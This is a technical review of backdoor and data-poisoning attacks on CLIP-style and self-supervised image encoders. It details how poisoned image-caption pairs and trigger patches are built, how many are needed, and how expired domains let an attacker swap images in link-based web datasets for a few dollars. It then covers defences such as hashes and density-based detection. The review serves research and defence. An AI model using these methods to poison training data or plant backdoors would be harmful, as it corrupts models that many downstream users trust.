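# Backdoors in Self-Supervised, Contrastive and Vision-Language Models

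## How these models are trained and what a backdoor in them is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors in neural networks began with classifiers trained on labelled images. Since about 2021, much of it has turned to image encoders and image-text models, which learn from enormous collections of images, either without labels or with whatever captions appeared beside them on web pages. Nobody reviews most of that material by hand, and many people who had no part in the training later build the models into their own systems.

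### Encoders and why many users share one

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. A single number in the list means little. What carries information is how close two embeddings are, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A good encoder gives two photographs of dogs a high similarity and a dog and a bus a low one.

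Training such a network takes far more computation than running it. The largest vision transformer in CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). SigLIP 2, a later model of the same type, processed 40 billion image-text examples during training, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Most users therefore download a trained encoder, freeze it (leave its weights unchanged) and add a small component on top. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, took this approach furthest for self-supervised learning, which trains a model without human labels, on a task made from the data itself. With their single frozen encoder, object detection and image segmentation work better than with specialised systems. They also distilled the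 seven-billion-parameter encoder into a family of smaller models for general use.

Many vision-language assistants, which are language models that answer in text about pictures, also use encoders to process images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders inside such assistants, and versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places. Some assistants no longer use a separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has none, for example, although a larger model in the same family still has one.

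### Training on images alone: SimCLR

Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that makes the matches from the images themselves, so it needs no labels.

Training draws a batch of $N$ images and applies two random augmentations to each. An augmentation is a random change, here a crop, a colour shift and a blur. The result is $2N$ views, in which every view has exactly one partner from the same original. The encoder $f$ turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that embedding to a shorter vector $z$. For a view $i$ and its partner $j$ the contrastive loss is

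$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch, which are the partner and $2(N-1)$ views of other images. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner from these views, so the loss is small when view $i$ resembles its partner much more than it resembles the others. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. At $\tau=0.1$, a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a candidate's odds by about 2.7. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all partnered views. Large batches help because they make the partner harder to pick out. At $N=8{,}192$, each view has 16,382 wrong candidates. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

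The choice of augmentations decides what the embedding will ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match crops by colour alone without learning anything about objects. Adding colour distortion closes that shortcut, and the embeddings became much more useful. (An attacker can exploit the same insensitivity, as work on frequency triggers shows.)

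*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduces BYOL, a method that doesn't use mismatched pairs. It trains one network to predict a second network's output for another view of the same image. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. Both networks could in principle end up giving the same output for every image, but Grill and colleagues never observed this. They credit the combination of the slow-moving average and an extra prediction stage, which only the first network has, with preventing it.

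### Training on captioned images: CLIP

CLIP takes its matches from the web. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with the text that accompanied them and trained two encoders side by side, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length and can be compared directly. A batch of $N$ pairs gives an $N\times N$ grid of similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$. The $N$ entries on the diagonal are true matches and the other $N(N-1)$ are mismatches. With CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs that makes more than a billion mismatches per step. The loss is SimCLR's, applied in both directions:

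$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term trains the model to pick the right caption for an image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for a caption. Training also adjusts $\tau$, but Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100.

*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still calls this kind of training the dominant way to obtain reusable visual embeddings. The loss is the main thing that has changed since. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes SigLIP, which replaces the search through the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for every cell of the grid. Each cell contributes $-\log\sigma(z_{ij}(\tau\,v_i\cdot t_j+b))$ to the loss, where $v_i$ and $t_j$ are the two embeddings, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $z_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a match and $-1$ for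 a mismatch, and $\tau$ (here a multiplier) and $b$ are learned numbers.

Both losses take the pairing as given, which is the important point for security. If somebody pairs a picture of a dog with a caption about a bus, training pulls those two embeddings together exactly as it would for a correctly matched pair.

### From an embedding to a label

Neither scheme produces a classifier. A later user has to make one, and there are two standard procedures.

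Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. The user writes a description of each class, typically in the form "A photo of a dog." The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model picks the class whose description is closest to the picture. The example below uses invented similarities for a photograph of a dog and three possible classes. To get the probabilities, the similarities are multiplied by 100, the largest multiplier CLIP allows, and passed through a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. The last two columns show the results for the same photograph with a trigger added by an attacker who has planted a backdoor targeting "bus".

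| Class description | Similarity, plain photo | Probability | Similarity, with trigger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.19 | below 0.01% |
| A photo of a bus. | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.29 | 99.96% |

Small movements of the embedding are enough. A lead of 0.03 already makes "dog" twenty times as probable as "cat".

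A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. The user collects labelled pictures, embeds them and fits one set of weights per class. A class's score is the dot product of its weights and the embedding. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the dog photograph's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). If the fitted weights are (2, 5) for dog, (4, 2) for cat and (−3, 1) for bus, the scores are 5.2, 4.0 and −1.0, so the probe predicts dog. If the trigger moves the embedding to (−0.8, 0.6), the scores become 1.4, −2.0 and 3.0, and the probe predicts bus, even though the user fitted the weights on clean pictures and nobody has tampered with them.

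Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification is also a linear classifier, with weights that the text encoder computes from the class descriptions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it did about as well as a linear classifier fitted on 16 labelled examples per class. However, the two procedures use different parts of the model. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) distinguishes three reusable outputs of CLIP: the image embedding, the text embedding and the score between them. Whether a later application inherits a backdoor depends on which of these outputs it uses.

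### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The standard definitions come from work on classifiers trained with labelled data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign classifier that read ordinary signs correctly but misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, which in other attacks may be a word or a whole concept. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label or meaning that the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger. *BadNets* also showed that a backdoor can affect people who later retrain the model. After Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

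Targeted poisoning is narrower than a backdoor attack. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misclassifies one particular input, chosen beforehand and carrying no trigger. For example, the attacker might want the model to classify one specific photograph as a basketball, whereas a backdoor would cause that error on any photograph with the trigger patch. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies both attacks on CLIP-style models.

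Three quantities describe such an attack. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, so 300 bad pairs among 3 million give a rate of 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen result. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It matters mainly in comparison with an unpoisoned model's clean accuracy, because users have no reason to suspect a poisoned model that scores about as well.

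An attack success rate can include inputs that the model would have assigned to the target class without any attack. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) added their trigger to pictures of house-number digits and ran them through a classifier built on an encoder with no backdoor. It assigned 37.5% of them to the target class, the digit one, because that was the most common class in the data. A success rate of 50% would therefore be weak evidence of a working backdoor on that dataset, but strong evidence on ImageNet, where random guessing over 1,000 classes would hit the target about once in a thousand tries. Targeted poisoning has only one test input, so Carlini and Terzis train 32 models and report the share that misclassify the chosen picture.

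That takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and Terzis also introduce a measure that needs less and is computed directly from the embeddings. Their backdoor z-score takes the average similarity between two random images that both carry the trigger, subtracts the average for two random images without it, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of similarities between images without the trigger. In their CLIP models, unrelated images had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78, about five standard deviations higher, when both carried the trigger. The measure doesn't require training a later classifier. A high score shows that the model embeds triggered images close together, but it doesn't alone show which label they will be given.

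The main difference from a labelled classifier is that an encoder outputs embeddings rather than labels. Someone who poisons labelled data writes the wrong label directly into the examples. With an encoder, the attacker can move the embedding of a triggered image towards, say, the region where buses lie, but a later user decides what the classes are and where the boundaries between them run. If that user sorts dog breeds, the triggered image will still be classified as some breed, and the attacker can't choose which. Zero-shot classification is more predictable for the attacker, who can guess that someone interested in buses will type the word "bus". CLIP adds another obstacle, because training can fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's instead of the reverse, which leaves the image encoder the attacker wanted to corrupt unchanged.

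### The data poisoner and the malicious supplier

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) separates control over training data from control over the model, a distinction that matters a great deal for encoders.

A data poisoner can only add training examples. The poisoner chooses the images and, if the data is captioned, their captions, but cannot choose the training method, set the weights or control what later users do. The number of examples is also limited. At the poison rates that earlier attacks on labelled data needed, an attacker would have to alter about a million images in CLIP's training set, which Carlini and Terzis consider unrealistic. They assume an attacker can poison 100 to 10,000 times fewer images.

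A malicious supplier alters a model's weights and then distributes the model. Jia and colleagues consider two such suppliers: a provider who trained the encoder, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, plants a backdoor and republishes it. Either can use their own images to keep adjusting the weights until the encoder gives triggered images the features the attacker wants and leaves the features of ordinary images unchanged. A data poisoner can't check and correct the model in this way. Jia and colleagues assume that the supplier can't access the labelled data a customer later collects or influence how the customer trains a classifier on it. The supplier also depends on the customer taking a model from an untrusted source, whereas a data poisoner can reach people who download only from the original, honest developer.

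Federated learning gives an attacker a position between these two. Several parties train a shared encoder without pooling their data, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks in which one participant submits corrupted updates. However the backdoor is planted, the attacker also needs some control over the deployed system's inputs, as NIST notes, because someone has to present the trigger.

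## Poisoning CLIP with 300 captioned images

In 2021 Carlini and Terzis showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP-style model by adding 300 false image-caption pairs to a training set of 3 million, about 0.01% of the data. After training, a small patch on a test image produced the attacker's chosen label about half the time. Carlini and Terzis say that they needed no new technical ideas, only an adaptation of existing attacks on labelled data. The new finding was how few poisoned examples the attack needed, since comparable attacks on labelled datasets had needed about 1% of the training examples.

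### Building the poisoned pairs

Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake certain images for basketballs. The attacker first collects a set $C$ of captions that describe basketballs. The simplest way is to search the training data for every caption that contains the word "basketball". Some of these captions describe something else, such as a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home, but the attack still works because most of them fit. The attacker could instead reuse the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, which produce captions such as "a toy basketball". This assumes the attacker knows how later users will phrase their class descriptions, so Carlini and Terzis did not use the templates in their backdoor experiments.

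For targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one chosen picture $x'$ with every caption in the set:

$$P=\{(x',c):c\in C\}.$$

For a backdoor, each pair has a different picture $x_i$, and the attacker stamps the same patch $b$ on all of them:

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c_i):c_i\in C\}.$$

The patch is a small checkerboard. The pictures under it can show anything, so the patch is the only thing they reliably share, and the only visual clue from which training can predict a basketball caption. The developer then trains on the original data plus $P$ without knowing that $P$ is there. (How an attacker gets pictures into a real web dataset is a separate problem, with its own literature.)

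A backdoor is harder for a model to learn than a targeted attack, because the model has to generalise from the patched pictures in the training set to patched pictures it has never seen. In a targeted attack, the picture is the same at test time as in training, so the model only has to memorise it. Carlini and Terzis expected this to be easy, because contrastively trained models have a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised classifiers, which is a sign of memorisation. The need to generalise is probably why a backdoor takes dozens or hundreds of examples, while a handful can be enough for a targeted attack.

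Developers of web datasets remove duplicates to clear away clutter, and their filters may not catch an attack that repeats one picture under many captions. Carlini and Terzis report that trivial changes to the picture or the wording get past exact matching without weakening the attack.

### Why the captions have to vary

Varying the captions is meant to make training move the image's embedding and not the caption's. The loss function shows where the choice between them arises. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model currently gives to caption $j$ as the match for image $i$. Leaving aside the rescaling of embeddings to unit length, training pushes the image embedding $v_i$ in the direction

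$$t_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,t_j .$$

This step moves the image's embedding towards its own caption $t_i$ and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. For a clean pair that the model already matches well, $p_{ii}$ is close to 1 and the two terms nearly cancel. For a patched photograph of a cat with a basketball caption, $p_{ii}$ starts close to 0 and the push is strong. A poisoned pair therefore has more influence on the weights than a typical clean pair, at least until the model has learned it. The caption's embedding is also pushed towards the image, and the loss favours neither movement over the other.

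If the attacker used a single caption 300 times, the text encoder could fit all 300 pairs by moving that caption's embedding to where the patched pictures already lie. The image encoder would hardly change, and the backdoor might not affect a later user who typed a different sentence about basketballs. With 300 different captions, the text encoder would have to move 300 embeddings while the clean pairs in the dataset kept pulling sentences about basketballs towards real pictures of basketballs. Changing how the image encoder responds to the patch fits all the poisoned pairs at once.

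Carlini and Terzis make this argument more briefly, saying that the model could modify every caption's embedding but that modifying the image's embedding is simpler. The explanation is convincing, but they did not measure the effect. Their ablations, which change one part of an attack at a time, don't compare varied captions with a repeated one. They did confirm that an attacker can corrupt the text encoder instead, as some later caption-only attacks aim to do.

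### Results on 3 million and 15 million pairs

The experiments used an open-source version of CLIP. Its image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of moderate size, and its text encoder was a transformer. Carlini and Terzis trained it on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web images, and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a larger collection of the same kind. They tested the models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using zero-shot classification and a linear probe fitted on 50,000 labelled images.

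Training one model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC. A single model can be used to test targeted attacks on several pictures, so 32 models were enough for all the targeted-attack experiments. The backdoor experiments allowed only one backdoor per model, so they needed 32 new models for each poison count, close to 10,000 GPU-hours in all. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

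For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random picture and a random ImageNet class as its false label. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million produced that label 40% of the time under zero-shot classification. On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones, needed a poison rate a thousand times higher.

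"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tested the backdoor with three poison counts between 150 and 1,500. With 300 patched images, the attack succeeded against zero-shot classifiers about 50% of the time. The backdoor sometimes failed against a linear probe even when it worked against zero-shot classification on the same model. With 300 poisoned image-caption pairs, only about one training batch in ten contained at least one of them, and each pair appeared 30 times during training.

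The counts are safer to use than the percentages here. The paper's text gives the lowest backdoor setting as 0.0005% of the data, which would be 15 images, but the plotted results start at 150 images (0.005%).

An attack that succeeds only 50% of the time is unreliable, but later attacks did better while poisoning the same share of the data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe almost perfect success at a poison rate of 0.01%, although they also found that the poisoned pairs stand out as outliers, which helps defenders. Tests of defences have often assumed that the attacker can poison more data. Most of the attacks in *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, used 1,500 poisoned pairs from the same 3-million-pair dataset.

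### Measuring a backdoor by similarity

Testing three poison counts took 10,000 GPU-hours, so a full set of ablations would have needed too much compute. Carlini and Terzis therefore switched to the backdoor z-score, which varies less between models, and trained eight models per setting instead of 32. In a model trained with 300 poisoned pairs, the average similarity between patched images was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 between ordinary images.

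They found that, for ordinary ImageNet pictures, the chance of two pictures having the same true label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. Images with embeddings as similar as those of the patched ones are therefore very likely to end up in the same class.

The printed definition of the score mistakenly divides the difference between the two average similarities by the variance of the ordinary similarities, whereas a z-score uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The reported values show that the calculation itself used the standard deviation. The difference is 0.78 − 0.1 = 0.68, which the paper describes as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing 0.68 by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the paper's scores for strong backdoors are between 5 and 6.

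A high score is best read as evidence that the model has learned to respond strongly to the patch, because the score doesn't show which label the patched images will get. Carlini and Terzis, however, treat it as a proxy for attack success and label it that way in their ablation plots.

### Placement, patch size and model size

In the main backdoor experiment, the patch was always in the upper left corner. To test whether its position mattered, Carlini and Terzis trained 80 models, using five poison counts from 75 to 1,500 and either fixed or random patch placement in the training pictures. They expected a fixed position to be easier to learn, and with 75 poisoned pictures it was, giving a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for random placement. Above about 300 pictures, random placement worked better. Extra examples added little to the fixed-corner attack but made the random-placement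 attack far stronger. The resulting backdoor worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image, while a backdoor learned from one corner weakened when the patch moved. Carlini and Terzis don't explain why random placement overtook fixed placement.

On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the attack began to work with a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, about 1/3,000 of the image, and only 75 poisoned examples. A 2 by 2 patch failed. A 16 by 16 patch, the size used in the main experiments, worked clearly better than the 4 by 4 one. Larger patches brought no significant improvement and may have weakened the attack slightly.

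Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million the outcome varied widely, with a score of 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. At 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. A likely reason is that a network needs spare capacity to learn a rule that appears in so few examples. The larger models were also more accurate, so a developer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a smaller network without losing accuracy. Carlini and Terzis shrank their network rather than enlarging it, which would have cost too much, so their results don't show what happens above 30 million parameters, which is small for an image-text model.

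### Poison count against poison rate

How vulnerable a model trained on a large dataset is depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the training data. If a backdoor needs 0.01% of the data, poisoning the original CLIP's 400 million pairs takes 40,000 images, four times the maximum that Carlini and Terzis consider realistic. If it needs 300 images, a model trained on 400 million pairs is as vulnerable as one trained on 3 million.

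In Carlini and Terzis's ablation on dataset size, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. They kept 300 poisoned pairs and cut the dataset from 3 million pairs to as few as 50,000. The z-score stayed almost constant, even though the poison rate rose sixtyfold. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was just as strong up to a million training pairs but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. They infer that once the model has seen enough poisoned examples, adding more clean data does not weaken the attack.

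A less alarming rule, that a backdoor needs a poison rate of roughly 0.005%, would fit these runs as well as a rule about the number of poisoned pairs. In the runs with 300 poisoned pairs, the poison rate never fell below 0.01%. In the runs with 75, the backdoor was still strong at a rate of 0.0075% (a million training pairs) and had weakened at 0.00375% (2 million). If the rule about rates is right, 300 poisoned pairs would begin to fail somewhere between 4 and 8 million training pairs, but the ablation stopped at 3 million. The ablation does show that once the backdoor has taken hold, raising the poison rate further makes little difference.

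*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested targeted poisoning on a much larger training set. The researchers trained one CLIP model on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They chose ten target classes and an unrelated picture for each. For each class, they found 1,000 pairs whose captions mentioned it, replaced the images with the chosen picture and left the captions unchanged. The model gave six of the ten pictures the false label. In the same training run, the researchers also tried to make the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten other harmless pictures as unsafe, again with 1,000 replacements each. Nine of those attacks worked.

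Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and attacked 24 pictures with 35 false captions each. Their method, which selects and rewrites captions to suit the target class, succeeded for 95.8% of the pictures, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method of choosing captions. When they varied the number of false captions, success levelled off at about 35 per picture. The dataset stayed the same size, so this test can't separate the effect of the number of false captions from that of their share of the dataset.

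The table compares these targeted attacks. For the study by Yao and colleagues, it uses the earlier caption method, which is closer to what the other researchers did.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target | Poison rate per target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
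| Yao and colleagues, earlier caption method | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 62.5% |
| *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

Neither the number of poisoned pairs nor the poisoning rate explains these results on its own. Fifteen poisoned pairs in YFCC did worse than three in Conceptual Captions, and a thousand in LAION-400M did only moderately better than those three. The LAION attack also did about as well as the attack on a million pairs, at a fourteenth of the rate. It used a dataset 400 times larger but only about 29 times as many poisoned pairs per target. This suggests that an attacker needs more examples in a larger dataset, but far fewer than a fixed rate would require.

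That estimate is rough because the experiments differ in their image encoders, captions and length of training, and the LAION figure is based on ten pictures. If each of the first two rows is based on 32 models, they differ by about 13 successes to 6, which could be partly chance. None of these attacks used a trigger, so they don't show whether 300 patched pictures would be enough to backdoor a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs.

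Experiments on language models give better controlled evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Clean data can even strengthen a poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data of a small digit classifier, which raised the patch's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the clean examples let the model attribute the false label to the patch and not to the task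 as a whole. A web dataset for CLIP already provides this kind of contrast, since almost none of its images carry the patch.

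## Whether real web datasets can be poisoned, and one that contained a backdoor by accident

The experiments in the last section started with the false pairs already in the training set, but a real attacker first has to get them there. Many public image-text datasets make this easier because they don't include the images themselves.

### Datasets made of links

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how curators build these datasets. They start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extract the address of each image together with its alt text, the short description that web pages attach to pictures. They download the images, filter the pairs and train models on them as a test. Then they publish only the addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images again.

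In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues attribute this arrangement to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion pairs, take up several hundred terabytes, and the curators don't own the rights to them.

The published list stays fixed while the websites change. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), 21.4% of the image links in the smallest version of CommonPool, another dataset of this kind, failed to download in April 2025, though all of them had worked in March 2023. Of the 2.7 million failed links, 1.5 million pointed to websites that were no longer available.

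The security problem is a link that still works but now returns a different picture. A dead link does no harm to a model, since the download tool skips it.

### Expired domains

If the holder of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone else can register it. The new holder then controls what every old image address on that domain returns, while the dataset's list still pairs each address with its original caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the later user see different pictures at the same address.

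To measure the exposure, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if it had no entry in the domain name system (DNS), then checked which of those were for sale. The table gives their figures for six datasets, and the last column is a lower bound.

| Dataset | Released | Pairs | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
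|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of it. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some of the first domains had expired in that time.

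The attacker can't change the captions, so the attack depends on finding image addresses whose captions already suit it, but this turned out to be a weak restriction. The LAION-400M experiment described earlier, which succeeded for six of ten pictures, used only captions whose images were on domains the researchers could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced the images in their own copy of the data. Controlling such domains should also be enough to plant a backdoor, which needs suitable captions and pictures the attacker chooses, but they tested only targeted poisoning.

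An attacker who buys an expired domain can reach only people who download the dataset afterward. To count these downloads, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues registered six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made few unrelated requests. Even by this strict rule, Conceptual Captions had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. Across all the datasets, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

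### Whether anyone has done it

The same researchers looked for signs of a real attack by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. For Conceptual Captions, they had the original images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain matched, and its new owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. They also compared the files exactly and found two more candidates, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse temporarily and had re-encoded the images.

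By August 2022, 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed enough that their embeddings detectably differed from those of the originals. Researchers inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

In the 2024 version of their paper, they wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Their search is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because it covered two datasets and could not catch every attack. It would have missed a website's original owner swapping the pictures, or an attacker who spread poisoned images in Conceptual Captions across many domains, with a few on each.

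### Integrity hashes and what maintainers have done

A maintainer can remove the weakness by storing the images instead of only linking to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly because other people can change what a link on the open web returns. Copyright doesn't prevent it from storing the images because they are in the public domain, but most web datasets don't have that option.

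Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the image file, with every link in a dataset. The download tool recalculates the fingerprint and discards any file that doesn't match. An attacker has no practical way to make a different image with the same fingerprint.

A hash check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, because a website that resizes or compresses an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, although nobody had found an attack in the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image is only resized or recompressed, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M uses them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image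 to match a perceptual hash.

A matching hash proves only that the picture hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash. If an attacker replaced the picture before then, the replacement will match. This matters for LAION-400M because nobody had kept its original image files, so the hashes were presumably calculated from a later copy.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets what they had found. Six of them (Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) now come with SHA-256 cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the tool behind about three quarters of the download traffic. By default, the tool calculates and saves a hash for each file it downloads, but compares it with the published one only if the user turns on the check. According to the documentation, the check is for people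 who want to be "extra safe", and some of the images it rejects are still good.

Experience with two older face datasets suggests that many users won't turn on hash checking. PubFig and FaceScrub both included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large link-based datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

In early 2023, LAION, the non-profit organisation behind several of these datasets, calculated hashes for LAION-5B to keep false images out. That December it withdrew the dataset after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Thiel and two child-protection organisations supplied hashes of such material, and LAION (2024) compared them with its own and removed 2,236 links without opening any. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, is still a list of 5.5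 billion links, and users can keep new images out only if they check their downloads against the stored hashes.

### Finding poisoned pairs by local density

Hashes can't detect a false pair that was in the dataset from the start. Huang, Erfani and colleagues look for such pairs in the embeddings in *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*. They found that in CLIP models trained on poisoned data, poisoned examples are much farther from their nearest neighbours than clean examples are.

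This is consistent with the earlier finding that patched images lie close together, because there are so few of them. A patched cat image lies away from the other cat images and close only to other patched images. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 2,000 images contains 0.2 patched images on average, so a patched image in the sample is usually the only one.

Distance alone is a poor test, since a clean photograph of a rare subject can also be far from everything else. A density ratio compares an image's isolation with that of its neighbours. In a simple form, let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(x)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

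$$r(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(y)}.$$

An image scores around 1 if it is about as isolated as its neighbours. A high score means the image is isolated while its nearest neighbours are crowded together.

Suppose embeddings are single numbers and $k=2$. Five photographs of a common subject lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Three photographs of a rare subject lie at 30, 35 and 40, and one patched image lies at 10.

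| Image | Position | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subject | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Rare subject | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Patched image | 10 | 7 | 5.25 |

The patched image's nearest neighbours lie at 4 and 3, and their own distances are 2 and 1, so its score is (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25. A detector that used distance alone would have flagged the photograph at 30 first.

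The example also shows how the method can fail. If two more patched images lie at 10.1 and 10.2, they become the nearest neighbours of the one at 10, and its score drops to 1.5, the same as the rare photograph's. The detector works best when there are too few poisoned images to fill one another's neighbourhoods. At a poison rate of 1%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of them, and the detector would need to use well over 20 neighbours. The method suits this threat well because an attacker who buys expired domains can rarely reach so high a rate.

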